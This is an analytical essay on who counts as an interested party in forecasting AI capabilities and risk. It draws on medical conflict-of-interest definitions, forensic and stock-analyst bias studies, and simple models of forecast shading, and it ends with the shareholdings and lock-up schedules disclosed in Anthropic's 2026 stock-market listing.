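# Who Counts as an Interested Party in Forecasting AI Capabilities and Risk

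## What makes someone an interested party

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how much harm it may cause. Governments and investors act on these estimates. Many forecasters have a stake, meaning they could gain or lose something depending on what happens, what others believe, or what someone does in response to the forecast. A forecaster is an interested party if that stake could plausibly change the forecast, whether or not it has.

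Forecasters disagree about the chance that AI systems will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put it at 60% or more. A month earlier, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research put it a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Some of the gap may come from wording, since Clark means a system that could plausibly build its own successor and Greenblatt means "full AI R&D automation". A campaigner from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, might repeat Clark's 60% at a rally.

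Each of them could gain if the audience believes the number. Anthropic sells AI systems and raises money from investors, and an investor who expects such systems to do research on their own within three years should pay more for a stake in the company. Clark gains if Anthropic does, but he could also lose, since a legislator who believes him may want to regulate the company, and he also lists several ways automated research could go wrong. A funder who moves from 15% to 30% has reason to spend more on AI safety soon, and people who already live on safety grants are the obvious recipients. According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI has run on $600,000 since 2023 and used the money to build a presence in more than 15 countries and bring 300 people to a protest in London. Belief in a near date would bring it donors and volunteers,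 and perhaps help it achieve a pause.

So all three have something to gain from a high number, but that doesn't mean any of the numbers is too high. Medicine has a well-developed vocabulary for this distinction.

### Conflict of interest

The medical literature still builds on the definition in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson in the New England Journal of Medicine. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) repeats this definition with Thompson's examples. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and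 Practice* (2009) keeps the same structure but refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) is slightly stricter, requiring that people reasonably believe the risk is substantial.

The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, which for a forecaster is accuracy. Secondary interests are the other things a person may want out of the work. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the second chapter of a National Academies report, lists promotion, recognition and favours to friends among them, as well as money. Most of these interests are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. The chapter explains that conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to quantify and to regulate fairly.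 It does not treat money as more corrupting than ambition or friendship. A definition limited to money would cover an AI founder's shares but miss most of what a campaigner stands to gain or lose from the same forecast.

A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation. The committee wrote that it exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so identifying a conflict is not the same as finding bias. The committee gave two reasons for not examining motives. Outsiders can rarely establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Thompson adds that people are not always fully aware of their own motives. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, shows the difficulty (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). One participant attributed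 a sceptical estimate to "mostly a hidden bias", on the grounds that the sceptic did not want the thing to be true. The reply was that the sceptic obviously could not prove otherwise. The accuser could not prove the charge either, so a test based on motives could not settle the dispute.

People with a conflict of interest often argue that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. Thompson answers that most of the people affected cannot judge the results, and that the few who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This problem is worse for forecasts than for most professional judgments. Nobody can score a forecast for the end of 2028 until then, and the laws and investments it prompted will already be in place.

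The medical evidence also shows how hard it is to infer bias from a stake. Articles on company-sponsored trials are more likely than others to reach conclusions that favour the company's product. The Institute of Medicine committee thought this raised legitimate questions, but it accepted that companies may pay for trials they expect to succeed. Similarly, people who expect rapid AI progress are presumably more likely to join AI companies. Because of this selection effect, high estimates from insiders do not by themselves show that the job raised those estimates.

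Some of the medical framework fits forecasting less well. Doctors have recognised duties to their patients, but anyone can publish a probability. A forecaster's duty has to come from offering a number as a forecast, which invites others to rely on its accuracy. The pause campaigner might also deny that preventing a catastrophe is a *secondary* interest. The committee had a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a clash between two duties that each have some claim to come first, as when keeping a patient's secret would put another person in danger. That may well describe the campaigner's position when deciding what to say in public, or whether to say anything. But accuracy still comes first for someone stating a date or a probability, because how bad an event would be is no evidence about when it will come.

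### What the stake is in

The gains in the opening example differ in what has to happen before the forecaster collects.

Some stakes depend on the event itself. If AI does take over AI research by 2028, some engineers may lose their jobs and some owners of data centres may get rich, whatever anyone predicted. A stake of this kind gives a forecaster no reason to mislead other people, because their beliefs don't change what the forecaster gains or loses. It can still give the forecaster a reason to want one answer, and so encourage motivated reasoning, in which someone sincerely reaches the conclusion they have reason to want. The forum accusation was of this sort. Nearly everyone has some stake in what happens with AI, so having one does little to distinguish one forecaster from another.

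Other gains come as soon as enough people believe the forecast, whether or not it is true. A share price can rise in 2026 because of a forecast about 2028, and a shareholder can sell in 2027. Belief in a forecast can also bring donations, job applications and invitations to speak before anyone knows whether it was right.

Other gains and losses depend on what action is taken. A law that requires safety tests brings work to testers, a ban on chip exports reduces chip makers' sales, and a pause achieves PauseAI's goal. If one official makes the decision, that official's view may matter far more than what people generally believe. Action can also make a forecast hard to check. If a warning about automation in 2028 leads to a pause and the automation never comes, the forecaster can claim that the warning worked, and it will be hard to show otherwise.

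In practice the three overlap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. They cite as a precedent Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which the semiconductor industry adopted as a shared plan and worked to keep up with. A developer who persuades investors that a capability is near may therefore help it arrive sooner.

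A forecaster can also have a stake in being right, and this one favours accuracy. Suppose a client charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This is the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and states *q* expects to pay

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

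The forecaster has no control over the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 60% raises the expected penalty to 0.30. Honesty is therefore in the forecaster's interest, provided that the question gets a clear answer while the forecaster still cares, and that the penalty is large compared with whatever else is at stake.

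Publishing a forecast can make the forecaster an interested party. Before publication, wanting to be right is a reason to look for the truth, but afterwards it is also a reason to defend the published number or hope for a generous ruling on whether the event has occurred.

A shareholder in an AI company has a stake both in whether a predicted event happens and in whether other people believe it will, and which matters more depends on timing. Before buying, an investor wants an accurate private forecast, and Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value because investors have "skin in the game". After buying, an investor who talks about the shares in public also gains financially from other people's optimism. The purchase is therefore better evidence of what the investor believes than a later interview.

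A lobbyist has a stake in what action is taken, such as how a vote goes. Openly arguing a client's case creates no conflict of interest, because advocacy is the lobbyist's job and the audience knows to expect it. The conflict begins when the lobbyist presents a probability as a forecast, because the audience then expects accuracy while the client is paying the lobbyist to influence the vote.

A forecaster whom a client pays for accuracy often has no stake beyond being right, but the payment does not remove any other stake. If the forecaster also holds shares in a chip company, the shares may be worth far more than the fee. The form of payment can also discourage honesty. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster can do better by submitting an extreme number that occasionally wins than an honest one that usually comes fourth.

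### Interested, biased, mistaken, dishonest, opinionated

Arguments about AI forecasts tend to confuse having a stake in the outcome with forecasting badly. An engineer who owns shares in a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) is an interested party even if the engineer's short-run forecasts have scored as well as anyone's.

Bias is a systematic error in one direction, and a person can be biased without having a stake. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a survey question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even under a single definition of advanced AI. If one wording reliably leads a respondent to give dates that are too late, the respondent is biased but does not benefit from the error.

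A forecasting mistake can be isolated, like one Greenblatt describes making. He had expected AI systems to manage software tasks about four times as long as those they manage in the test suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He now thinks the factor is around 20. His work in AI safety at the time does not explain the error, which in any case led him to underestimate AI.

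A forecaster is dishonest only if the forecast they publish differs from what they believe. For example, a fund manager who believes the probability of an event is 10% but publishes 50% to raise the price of a holding is shading the forecast. Thompson distinguishes this from a conflict of interest. Once the secondary interest has distorted a judgment, he writes, the result is "the victory of the wrong interest", which is a different kind of offence.

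Another comment in the *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* thread puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. This extreme and confident view may be badly wrong, but its strength is not evidence that the commenter has a stake. Anyone who calls the commenter an interested party would have to say what the commenter stands to gain.

Anyone who calls a stake "plausible" under the definition of an interested party has a similar burden of proof. Thompson wanted to limit charges of conflict to circumstances that reasonable people, looking at public facts, would judge risky from past experience, because a looser standard would let people make the charge against anyone. AI forecasting has little past experience to draw on, so for now much of the evidence that a stake is plausible has to come from medicine and finance.

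### The forecasts, and what hangs on them

AI forecasts mostly take two forms. One gives a date for a capability, or the probability of a capability by a date, as Clark and Greenblatt do. The other gives a probability of harm, which may be conditional on the capability arriving. The chance of catastrophe *given* AGI differs from the overall chance of catastrophe, and people who quote one often seem to mean the other. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the capability is defined. In one survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

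AI forecasts come from several groups. Academic and industry researchers answer surveys, and crowds trade on prediction markets or enter numbers on public platforms. Modellers extrapolate from computing power, and organisations such as METR and Epoch AI track measured trends. Leaders of frontier developers give their own dates, some only one to four years away. Superforecasters, generalists with an accurate record on short-run questions, usually have no training in AI, while most AI researchers lack skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one group over the other.

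Thompson argues that a conflict of interest is worse when the secondary interest is large relative to ordinary income, when the tie is long and close, when the person has wide discretion, when the consequences spread, and when nobody can hold the person to account. Stakes in long-range AI forecasting deserve attention because forecasters have wide discretion and little accountability. They often choose the definition, the method and the inputs, and no one has a record of forecasting AGI correctly because it has not arrived in any form that settles the question.

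The consequences of a forecasting error vary most from case to case. An inflated estimate of 60% in a newsletter misleads some readers. A fund that buys data centres because of the same estimate can lose billions, and a government that restricts or subsidises an industry because of it imposes the error on people who never read the forecast. An understated estimate can do comparable damage by delaying precautions. The same stake is therefore a more serious conflict of interest when a decision depends on the forecast.

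Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers in advance for rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress. One example is the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, which is close to the event Clark and Greenblatt were forecasting. Much of the current evidence on such automation comes from researchers at frontier developers describing their own work, and Sarma and colleagues note that these researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's growing contribution. The developers also own the productivity figures and code records that could be used to check these accounts.

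## How a stake changes a forecast

A stake can change a forecast, or what the public thinks forecasters believe, in four ways: shading, motivated reasoning, selection effects and silence about unwelcome evidence. As an example of silence, a frontier developer that owns its productivity figures can publish the impressive ones and withhold the rest. Every published figure may be true, but readers will still expect faster automation than if they had seen all the figures.

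Of the ways a stake can change a forecast, only shading requires dishonesty. People can engage in motivated reasoning and still sincerely believe their forecasts. Selection effects don't require anyone to change their mind, since a company that hires only optimists will get optimistic forecasts even if each employee reports what they believed before they applied. Silence is harder to classify. An engineer whose contract forbids disclosure isn't being dishonest, and neither is one who sincearly, and perhaps conveniently, thinks a bad result came from a broken test. But someone who leaves the result out so that readers will overestimate a probability is deceiving them, even if they believe the probability they state.

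### Shading

Under the Brier score, a forecaster with no other stake does best by reporting honestly. Honest reporting is no longer the best strategy if the forecaster also gains from reporting a higher or lower number.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is *p* and reports *r*. The forecaster loses *a*(*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so *a* is the cost of being as wrong as possible. The forecaster also gains *b* for each unit of reported probability, meaning that a report of 1 brings in *b* more than a report of 0. The expected payoff is

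*br* − *a*(*r* − *p*)² − *ap*(1 − *p*).

Raising the report slightly brings in *b* per unit and costs 2*a*(*r* − *p*) per unit. At the honest report that cost is zero, so the first bit of exaggeration is almost free. Exaggerating further keeps paying until the two are equal, which happens at

*r* = *p* + *b*/(2*a*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *p* = 0.30, *a* = $1,000 and *b* = $200, the best report is 0.40. The extra ten points bring in $20 and raise the expected penalty from $210 to $220, which leaves the forecaster $10 better off. A report of 0.50 would bring in $40 and cost $40, so the forecaster might as well have been honest.

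The shift doesn't depend on *p*. The same forecaster would report a 30% belief as 40% and a 1% belief as 11%, and the second distortion is much worse if the event is a catastrophe. A penalty for inaccuracy shrinks the shift but never removes it, and limiting it to one percentage point requires *a* to be fifty times as large as *b*. For someone who gains when people think the event unlikely, *b* is negative and the reported probability is too low.

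*b* is the forecaster's stake multiplied by their influence. Suppose an employee has $2 million of equity in a frontier developer, and moving their reported probability from 0 to 1 would raise the value of that equity by 0.001%. Then *b* is $20, and with *a* still at $1,000 the shift is one percentage point. Most employees probably have less influence than that. A chief executive with the same equity and a hundred times the influence would have a *b* of $2,000, and under the formula would do best to report certainty whatever they believed. An executive usually has more reputation to lose too, which raises *a*, so the real shift would be smaller. A declared shareholding tells readers the stake, but to correct the forecast they would also need to know the forecaster's influence and *a*.

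Few real stakes rise linearly with the reported number. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) analyzes cases where the expert cares about a decision that the forecast will determine. In his running example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

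Suppose the threshold is 35%, the kickback is $20 and *a* is $1,000, as before. A forecaster who believes 30% can win the booking by reporting just over 35%, at an expected cost of $2.50. One who believes 10% would lose an expected $62.50, more than the kickback, and so stays honest. One who believes 50% has no reason to lie, because an honest report already wins the booking. A stake in a decision is therefore most dangerous when the honest forecast falls just short of the point at which the decision changes. If governments set explicit triggers for AI policy in advance, as the RAND study recommends, they will create thresholds of this kind, and people whose honest estimates are close to a trigger will have the most reason to shade their forecasts.

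Boutilier's remedy, which he calls a compensation rule, is for the client to design a payment that, combined with the expert's private gain from the decision, leaves the expert best off telling the truth. In the $200 example, the client could cancel the outside gain by charging the forecaster $200 for each unit of reported probability. This requires the client to know the expert's interests. If the client knows them only roughly, Boutilier can put a limit on how far the report will stray but cannot guarantee an honest one. The remedy is also unavailable when someone announces a date for AGI on a podcast, because there is no client to design the payment.

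A stake can also reward a forecaster for differing from other forecasters, in either direction. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity a correct forecast brings. Those who give the correct figure split the publicity. Suppose a hundred economists all know that growth will be 2% with a probability of 40%, and 1% or 3% with a probability of 30% each. If all of them say 2%, each expects 0.4% of the publicity. An economist who switches to 3% expects 30% of it. If publicity is all that matters, they will keep switching until forty say 2%, thirty say 1% and thirty say 3%. Their published forecasts then differ even though they all hold the same beliefs about growth.

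To test the model, Laster and colleagues collected 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, whose business depends on their own reputations, to stray furthest from the average forecast, and industrial companies, which want figures for internal planning, to stray least. On average, the independents strayed by 0.82 percentage points and the industrial companies by 0.37. The independents also made the largest errors. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is "necessarily indirect". Other economists had suggested that forecasters who stray are simply overconfident, and people with unusual opinions may also be more likely to become independent forecasters.

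The same authors looked for forecasts that favoured the employer's industry and didn't find them. They don't treat this as a refutation, because their categories didn't separate firms that gain a lot from growth from firms that gain little. They also discuss a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who could separate interests more clearly because importers and exporters benefit from opposite movements in the yen. Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would help the forecaster's employer. He called these "wishful expectations" and left open whether the forecasters did this knowingly.

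### Motivated reasoning

The shading formula calculates what a forecaster will report from a given belief, but motivated reasoning changes the belief itself. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but an employee who would like the technology to arrive soon comes to believe 40% and reports 40% because they believe it.

From outside, this looks exactly like the earlier example of shading, but the two respond differently to incentives. If the penalty *a* rises from $1,000 to $10,000, the shader's best report falls from 40% to 31%. The sincere employee still reports 40%, because they expect any other number to cost them more. A larger penalty might make the employee check the evidence more carefully, but the formula doesn't show how much that would help. Sincere bias also doesn't depend on influence, since a person with no audience has nothing to gain from shading but can still believe what they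 would like to be true. Asking forecasters to bet their own money won't expose this bias either, because they believe their forecasts and would be willing to bet on them.

The best evidence comes from the courts. Experts for the prosecution tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than experts for the defence do, but lawyers look for experts they think will support their side, so selection alone could produce the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem. He recruited experienced forensic experts by offering free training, then staged a fake legal consultation.

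Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They randomly assigned each expert to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The PCL-R is a psychopathy checklist that requires judgments such as whether a person is "glib", and the Static-99R is a simpler measure of the risk of reoffending. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. Because the assignment was random, the experts' earlier opinions can't explain the gap.

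The gap was larger on the checklist that needs more judgment. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, the difference on the Static-99R was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. The post also reports that the researchers discarded the data of four participants who became suspicious, and that the experts had heard hints of future work if the consultation went well. Because of these hints, the experiment gave the experts both a side and a possible income from it, and the results can't separate the effects of the two.

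The scores also can't show directly whether the experts were sincere. Some may have shaded them to please the client. Murrie thinks most people in the field try to be objective, and in Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* he says that not every participant showed the bias and that the experts were "less objective than they thought". He and his colleague Marcus Boccaccini later sent participants their own scores for comparison. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie says that when he asked who was most vulnerable to this sort of bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and younger experts named older ones. That sounds more like motivated reasoning than deliberate shading, although experts who shaded their scores on purpose probably wouldn't admit it.

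For AI forecasting, the difference between the two instruments seems more useful than the size of the effect. Points on a psychopathy checklist can't be converted into years until AGI, and even in real trials nobody knows how much the bias changes verdicts. But if a brief affiliation moved trained people most where the scoring left most to judgment, AGI forecasting, which has no scoring manual, should leave plenty of room for the same bias. The title of a summary from Palo Alto University, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, is consistent with this. However, an expert in a trial knows which of the two declared sides is paying, while staff at an AI company may not think of a forecast as helping a side, though their affiliation lasts years rather than a day.

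### Selection effects

During the internet boom of the 1990s, Jonathan Cohen left the investment bank Merrill Lynch. He used valuation models and couldn't accept company managers' projections. The bank then hired Henry Blodget, who did accept them. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, give this as an example of what critics alleged about the whole industry. Merrill Lynch's published forecasts could become more optimistic without either man changing his opinion.

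Hong and Kubik followed 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000, comparing each analyst's earnings forecasts with other analysts' forecasts for the same companies. They also tracked moves between ordinary firms and the ten or so most prestigious ones. In a typical year, 2.73% of experienced analysts at ordinary firms moved up to a prestigious one. The chance was about 90% higher for the most optimistic tenth, even after adjusting for accuracy. If these optimists are 10% of the candidates, they make up roughly 18% of those who move up in a single year, and the public hears more from analysts at prestigious firms.

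Accuracy also affected analysts' careers. The most accurate tenth were about 41% more likely than others to move up, and the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely to move down. This restrained the optimists, but less so as the boom went on. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by only 4.6 points from 1996 on. Accuracy also seemed to matter less, and optimism more, when the analyst's own firm had handled the company's share offering, though those estimates are less certain.

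These figures show what employers rewarded, but not what motivated the analysts. An analyst who notices that optimists get promoted has a reason to shade forecasts upward or to become sincerely optimistic. The firms may also just have hired people who were already optimists. Hong and Kubik had no data on pay, so they inferred rewards from job moves. To explain why even more analysts don't issue rosy forecasts, they suggest that some have a conscience and that a credible rosy report takes skill to write.

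*Career concerns of banking analysts* helps separate these explanations, because it studies analysts who cover banks that may one day hire them. Their first forecast of the year is relatively optimistic for a bank that could be a future employer, and their last is relatively pessimistic. The same analysts don't do this for banks that are unlikely to hire them, so a generally optimistic temperament can't be the reason. Sincere hope is also a poor explanation, since it would have to turn into pessimism towards the end of each year, and only about potential employers. Shading fits better, because a low final forecast is easy for the bank to beat, which its managers would presumably like, and the analysts who showed this pattern most strongly were more likely to move to a more reputable bank.

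The pattern grew stronger after the 2003 Global Settlement, in which US regulators tried to protect research from the demands of investment banking. Rules against one conflict of interest evidently don't remove the others, and may even make them matter more. Results from Ke and Yu (2006) suggest that analysts bias forecasts to get on better terms with managers and so obtain private information, a stake that rules about money could easily miss. The results held whether or not the analyst's firm did investment banking. An outside AI forecaster who depends on a developer for early access to its models has a similar reason to be agreeable.

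Career stakes don't always favour optimism. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus, even after adjusting for accuracy. So a junior employee may be safest near the average, while a self-employed forecaster gains from departing from it. But in a company where most people expect AGI within three years, a junior researcher who stays close to the consensus will give a date that looks extreme to outsiders. Self-selection into AI work may also have made the company's average unusual from the start.

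### Silence about unwelcome evidence

Leaving out results can change a reader's forecast substantially. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on whether AI will automate AI research by 2028, and a developer runs six tests. Each success is twice as likely if AI will do so as if it won't, and each failure is half as likely. Three tests succeed and three fail, so the full record should leave the reader at 50%. If the developer publishes only the successes, and the reader takes them for the whole record, the odds go from 1:1 to 8:1 and the probability rises to 89%, even though the developer has not stated a probability or made a false claim. A reader who knew there were six tests could guess that the other three had failed, which is a reason to publish the number of tests even when the results have to stay private.

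Medicine has the most data on how sponsors affect published evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, pooled earlier comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored trials with trials that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

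| What the reviewers compared | Ratio, industry-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

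A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The interval for the harms figure is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calls this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. But the review graded the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Sponsors also weren't assigned to trials at random, so companies may have funded trials that were already likely to succeed.

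Two findings make that innocent explanation less convincing. The Cochrane review found no sign that industry trials used worse methods on most of the standard checks, and industry trials did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. So the standard checks don't detect whatever favours the sponsor. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because it shows that the conclusions of industry studies fit their own results less well. Picking promising drugs would explain favourable results but not that mismatch, which looks like spin, although the finding rests on only six papers.

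The reviewers list other ways a sponsor can influence a trial, including the choice of research question, the design, the analysis, and the selection of results to report. More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and about 80% of those industry funded with others. The study had no comparison group without industry funding, and both percentages may be higher than for trials in general because striking successes probably attract more citations than failures. Trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor.

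Forensic experts' choice of what to report is closer to forecasting. To turn a Static-99R score into a reoffending rate, an expert must compare it with a group of past offenders, and the rate depends on the group. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts in which reporting practices differed according to the side the experts worked for. Those working for the prosecution were more likely to favour comparison with high-risk groups. Two experts who agree on the score can therefore give a court quite different impressions of the danger.

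AI forecasters make the same sort of choice when they decide which trend to extend or which definition of AGI to use. I would not expect a ratio of 1.27 to hold for them, since forecasts don't have sponsors in the sense that drug trials do. But forecasters have more room to choose, because they can look at several measures of progress and then write about one, whereas a well-run trial fixes its main outcome in advance.

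### When the answer comes late or never

The shading formula assumes that the forecaster will eventually pay for being wrong. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will collect the penalty, an *a* of $1,000 has the same effect as an *a* of $100. The employee with $2 million of equity and a *b* of $20 would then shade by ten percentage points instead of one. If nobody will ever collect the penalty, the forecaster does best under the formula by reporting 0 or 1. The only remaining restraint is that an audience may stop believing someone who sounds too certain.

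One possible substitute is to score a forecaster against another person's forecast, without waiting for the event. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) analyses such a scheme, in which forecasters gain little by misreporting if the other person, the "reference agent", has enough information of their own. This could help with questions that never resolve, but it would help much less when the two people share a stake, since two shareholders in the same company could both report high numbers and score well.

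Even a forecaster who cares only about the score may misbehave if the forecast affects the event. The forecaster can then influence the *p*(1 − *p*) term of the Brier penalty, which shrinks as the event becomes more certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that scoring rules that normally reward honesty may then reward manipulation. In the extreme case, the announced probability becomes the true one, so announcing 50% brings an expected penalty of 0.25 and announcing 90% brings 0.09. The forecaster does better by making the event more certain, whether or not anyone wants it to happen. Chan also constructs scoring rules that avoid this problem. AI forecasts that attract investment also affect events, though far less than in the extreme case.

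The long wait to check AI forecasts also changes what the studies of economists and analysts imply here. In Laster and colleagues' model, individual forecasts scatter but their average stays roughly right, because when too many are high, a low one is more likely to win the prize alone. That correction requires a winner, who could be identified each year from the growth figures. Laster and colleagues also mention a rival idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists keep calling people with extreme opinions whether or not those people turn out to be right. This hypothesis seems to fit AGI forecasts better, and it includes nothing that pulls the average back towards the truth. Stock analysts still leaned towards what employers liked even though their earnings forecasts were checked every year, so a similar reward should have more effect on AI forecasters, whose forecasts may not be checked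 for a decade.

The forensic experiment needs the least adjustment to apply to AI forecasting, because nobody was going to score those experts against what the offenders later did. Most AI forecasters who give a date for AGI are in much the same position.

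## Financial stakes: developers, employees, investors and chip firms

Outsiders usually have to guess the size of a forecaster's financial stake in a forecast. They can now look up the holdings of Anthropic's main owners, because the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and securities law required it to publish them.

### Founders and staff

Each of Anthropic's seven founders had about 240 million shares before the listing and sold 3,378,378 of them at $83, for $280 million. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept 237 million shares. Jack Clark, who gave the 60% estimate for automated AI research, kept 239 million. Each of these holdings is worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 1% rise in the share price adds almost $200 million. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity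 to philanthropy. Even if they disregard the pledged shares, each founder gains about $40 million from a 1% rise.

They can't sell most of it yet. The table combines the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* with the staff rules in Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

| Who holds the shares | First chance to sell | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1.4% of their holdings, in the offering itself | Up to 29% by mid-May 2027, and the remainder by mid-November 2027 |
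| Current and former staff | 10% on the first trading day | 35% after the first published results, then only through sales plans fixed in advance |
| Companies that bought privately alongside the offering | No lock-up, but securities law restricts resale | The same restrictions |
| Buyers in the public offering | At once | At once |

The founders therefore had much less to gain personally from a high share price in the week of the listing than from a high price a year later. The company had more reason to want a high price that week, because it sold 956 million new shares and every extra dollar on the offer price brought in nearly $1 billion. A founder who sells in November 2027 will benefit from any forecast about the end of 2028 that investors still believe at the time of the sale.

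Ordinary staff hold far less, although Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicts that the listing will create thousands of millionaires on paper. The fixed sales plans stop an engineer from selling in a hurry after bad news at work, but the engineer knows the sale dates in advance and still gains from anything that raises the price by then.

Employees who leave keep their vested equity, so they can have a financial interest long after they stop working on AI. They normally forfeit their unvested equity, which contributes to a selection effect because some employees who come to think the company is dangerous may stay to avoid losing that money.

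Stock options can reward belief in extreme outcomes. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worthless if the shares end up below that price. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and investors think the shares are equally likely to be worth $80 or $120. The option will pay $10 on average. If investors come to expect either $40 or $160, the average share value is still $100, but the option's average payout rises to $30. Convincing investors that AI will either transform the economy or flop therefore helps an option holder but not an ordinary shareholder. This matters less for people who received options when Anthropic was small, because an option behaves almost like a share when its fixed price is far below the share's value.

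OpenAI's staff and executives have similar interests but fewer chances to sell shares, because the company is still private and may list in 2027. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it needs investors to be optimistic now. Private companies can still arrange for employees to sell shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, capped at $2 million each. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programmes have been larger. Elon Musk, whose AI business is part of SpaceX, cannot sell his SpaceX shares until June 2027.

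### Investors, chip makers and traders

Amazon and Google each own more than 5% of Anthropic, a stake worth over $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Venture capital firms also hold large stakes. All of these investors gain if the public expects AI to improve quickly and profitably, and some help to form that expectation. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that three days before the listing, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital told a conference that Anthropic was one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. That may well be true, but Gerstner was an early investor in the company and already owned shares.

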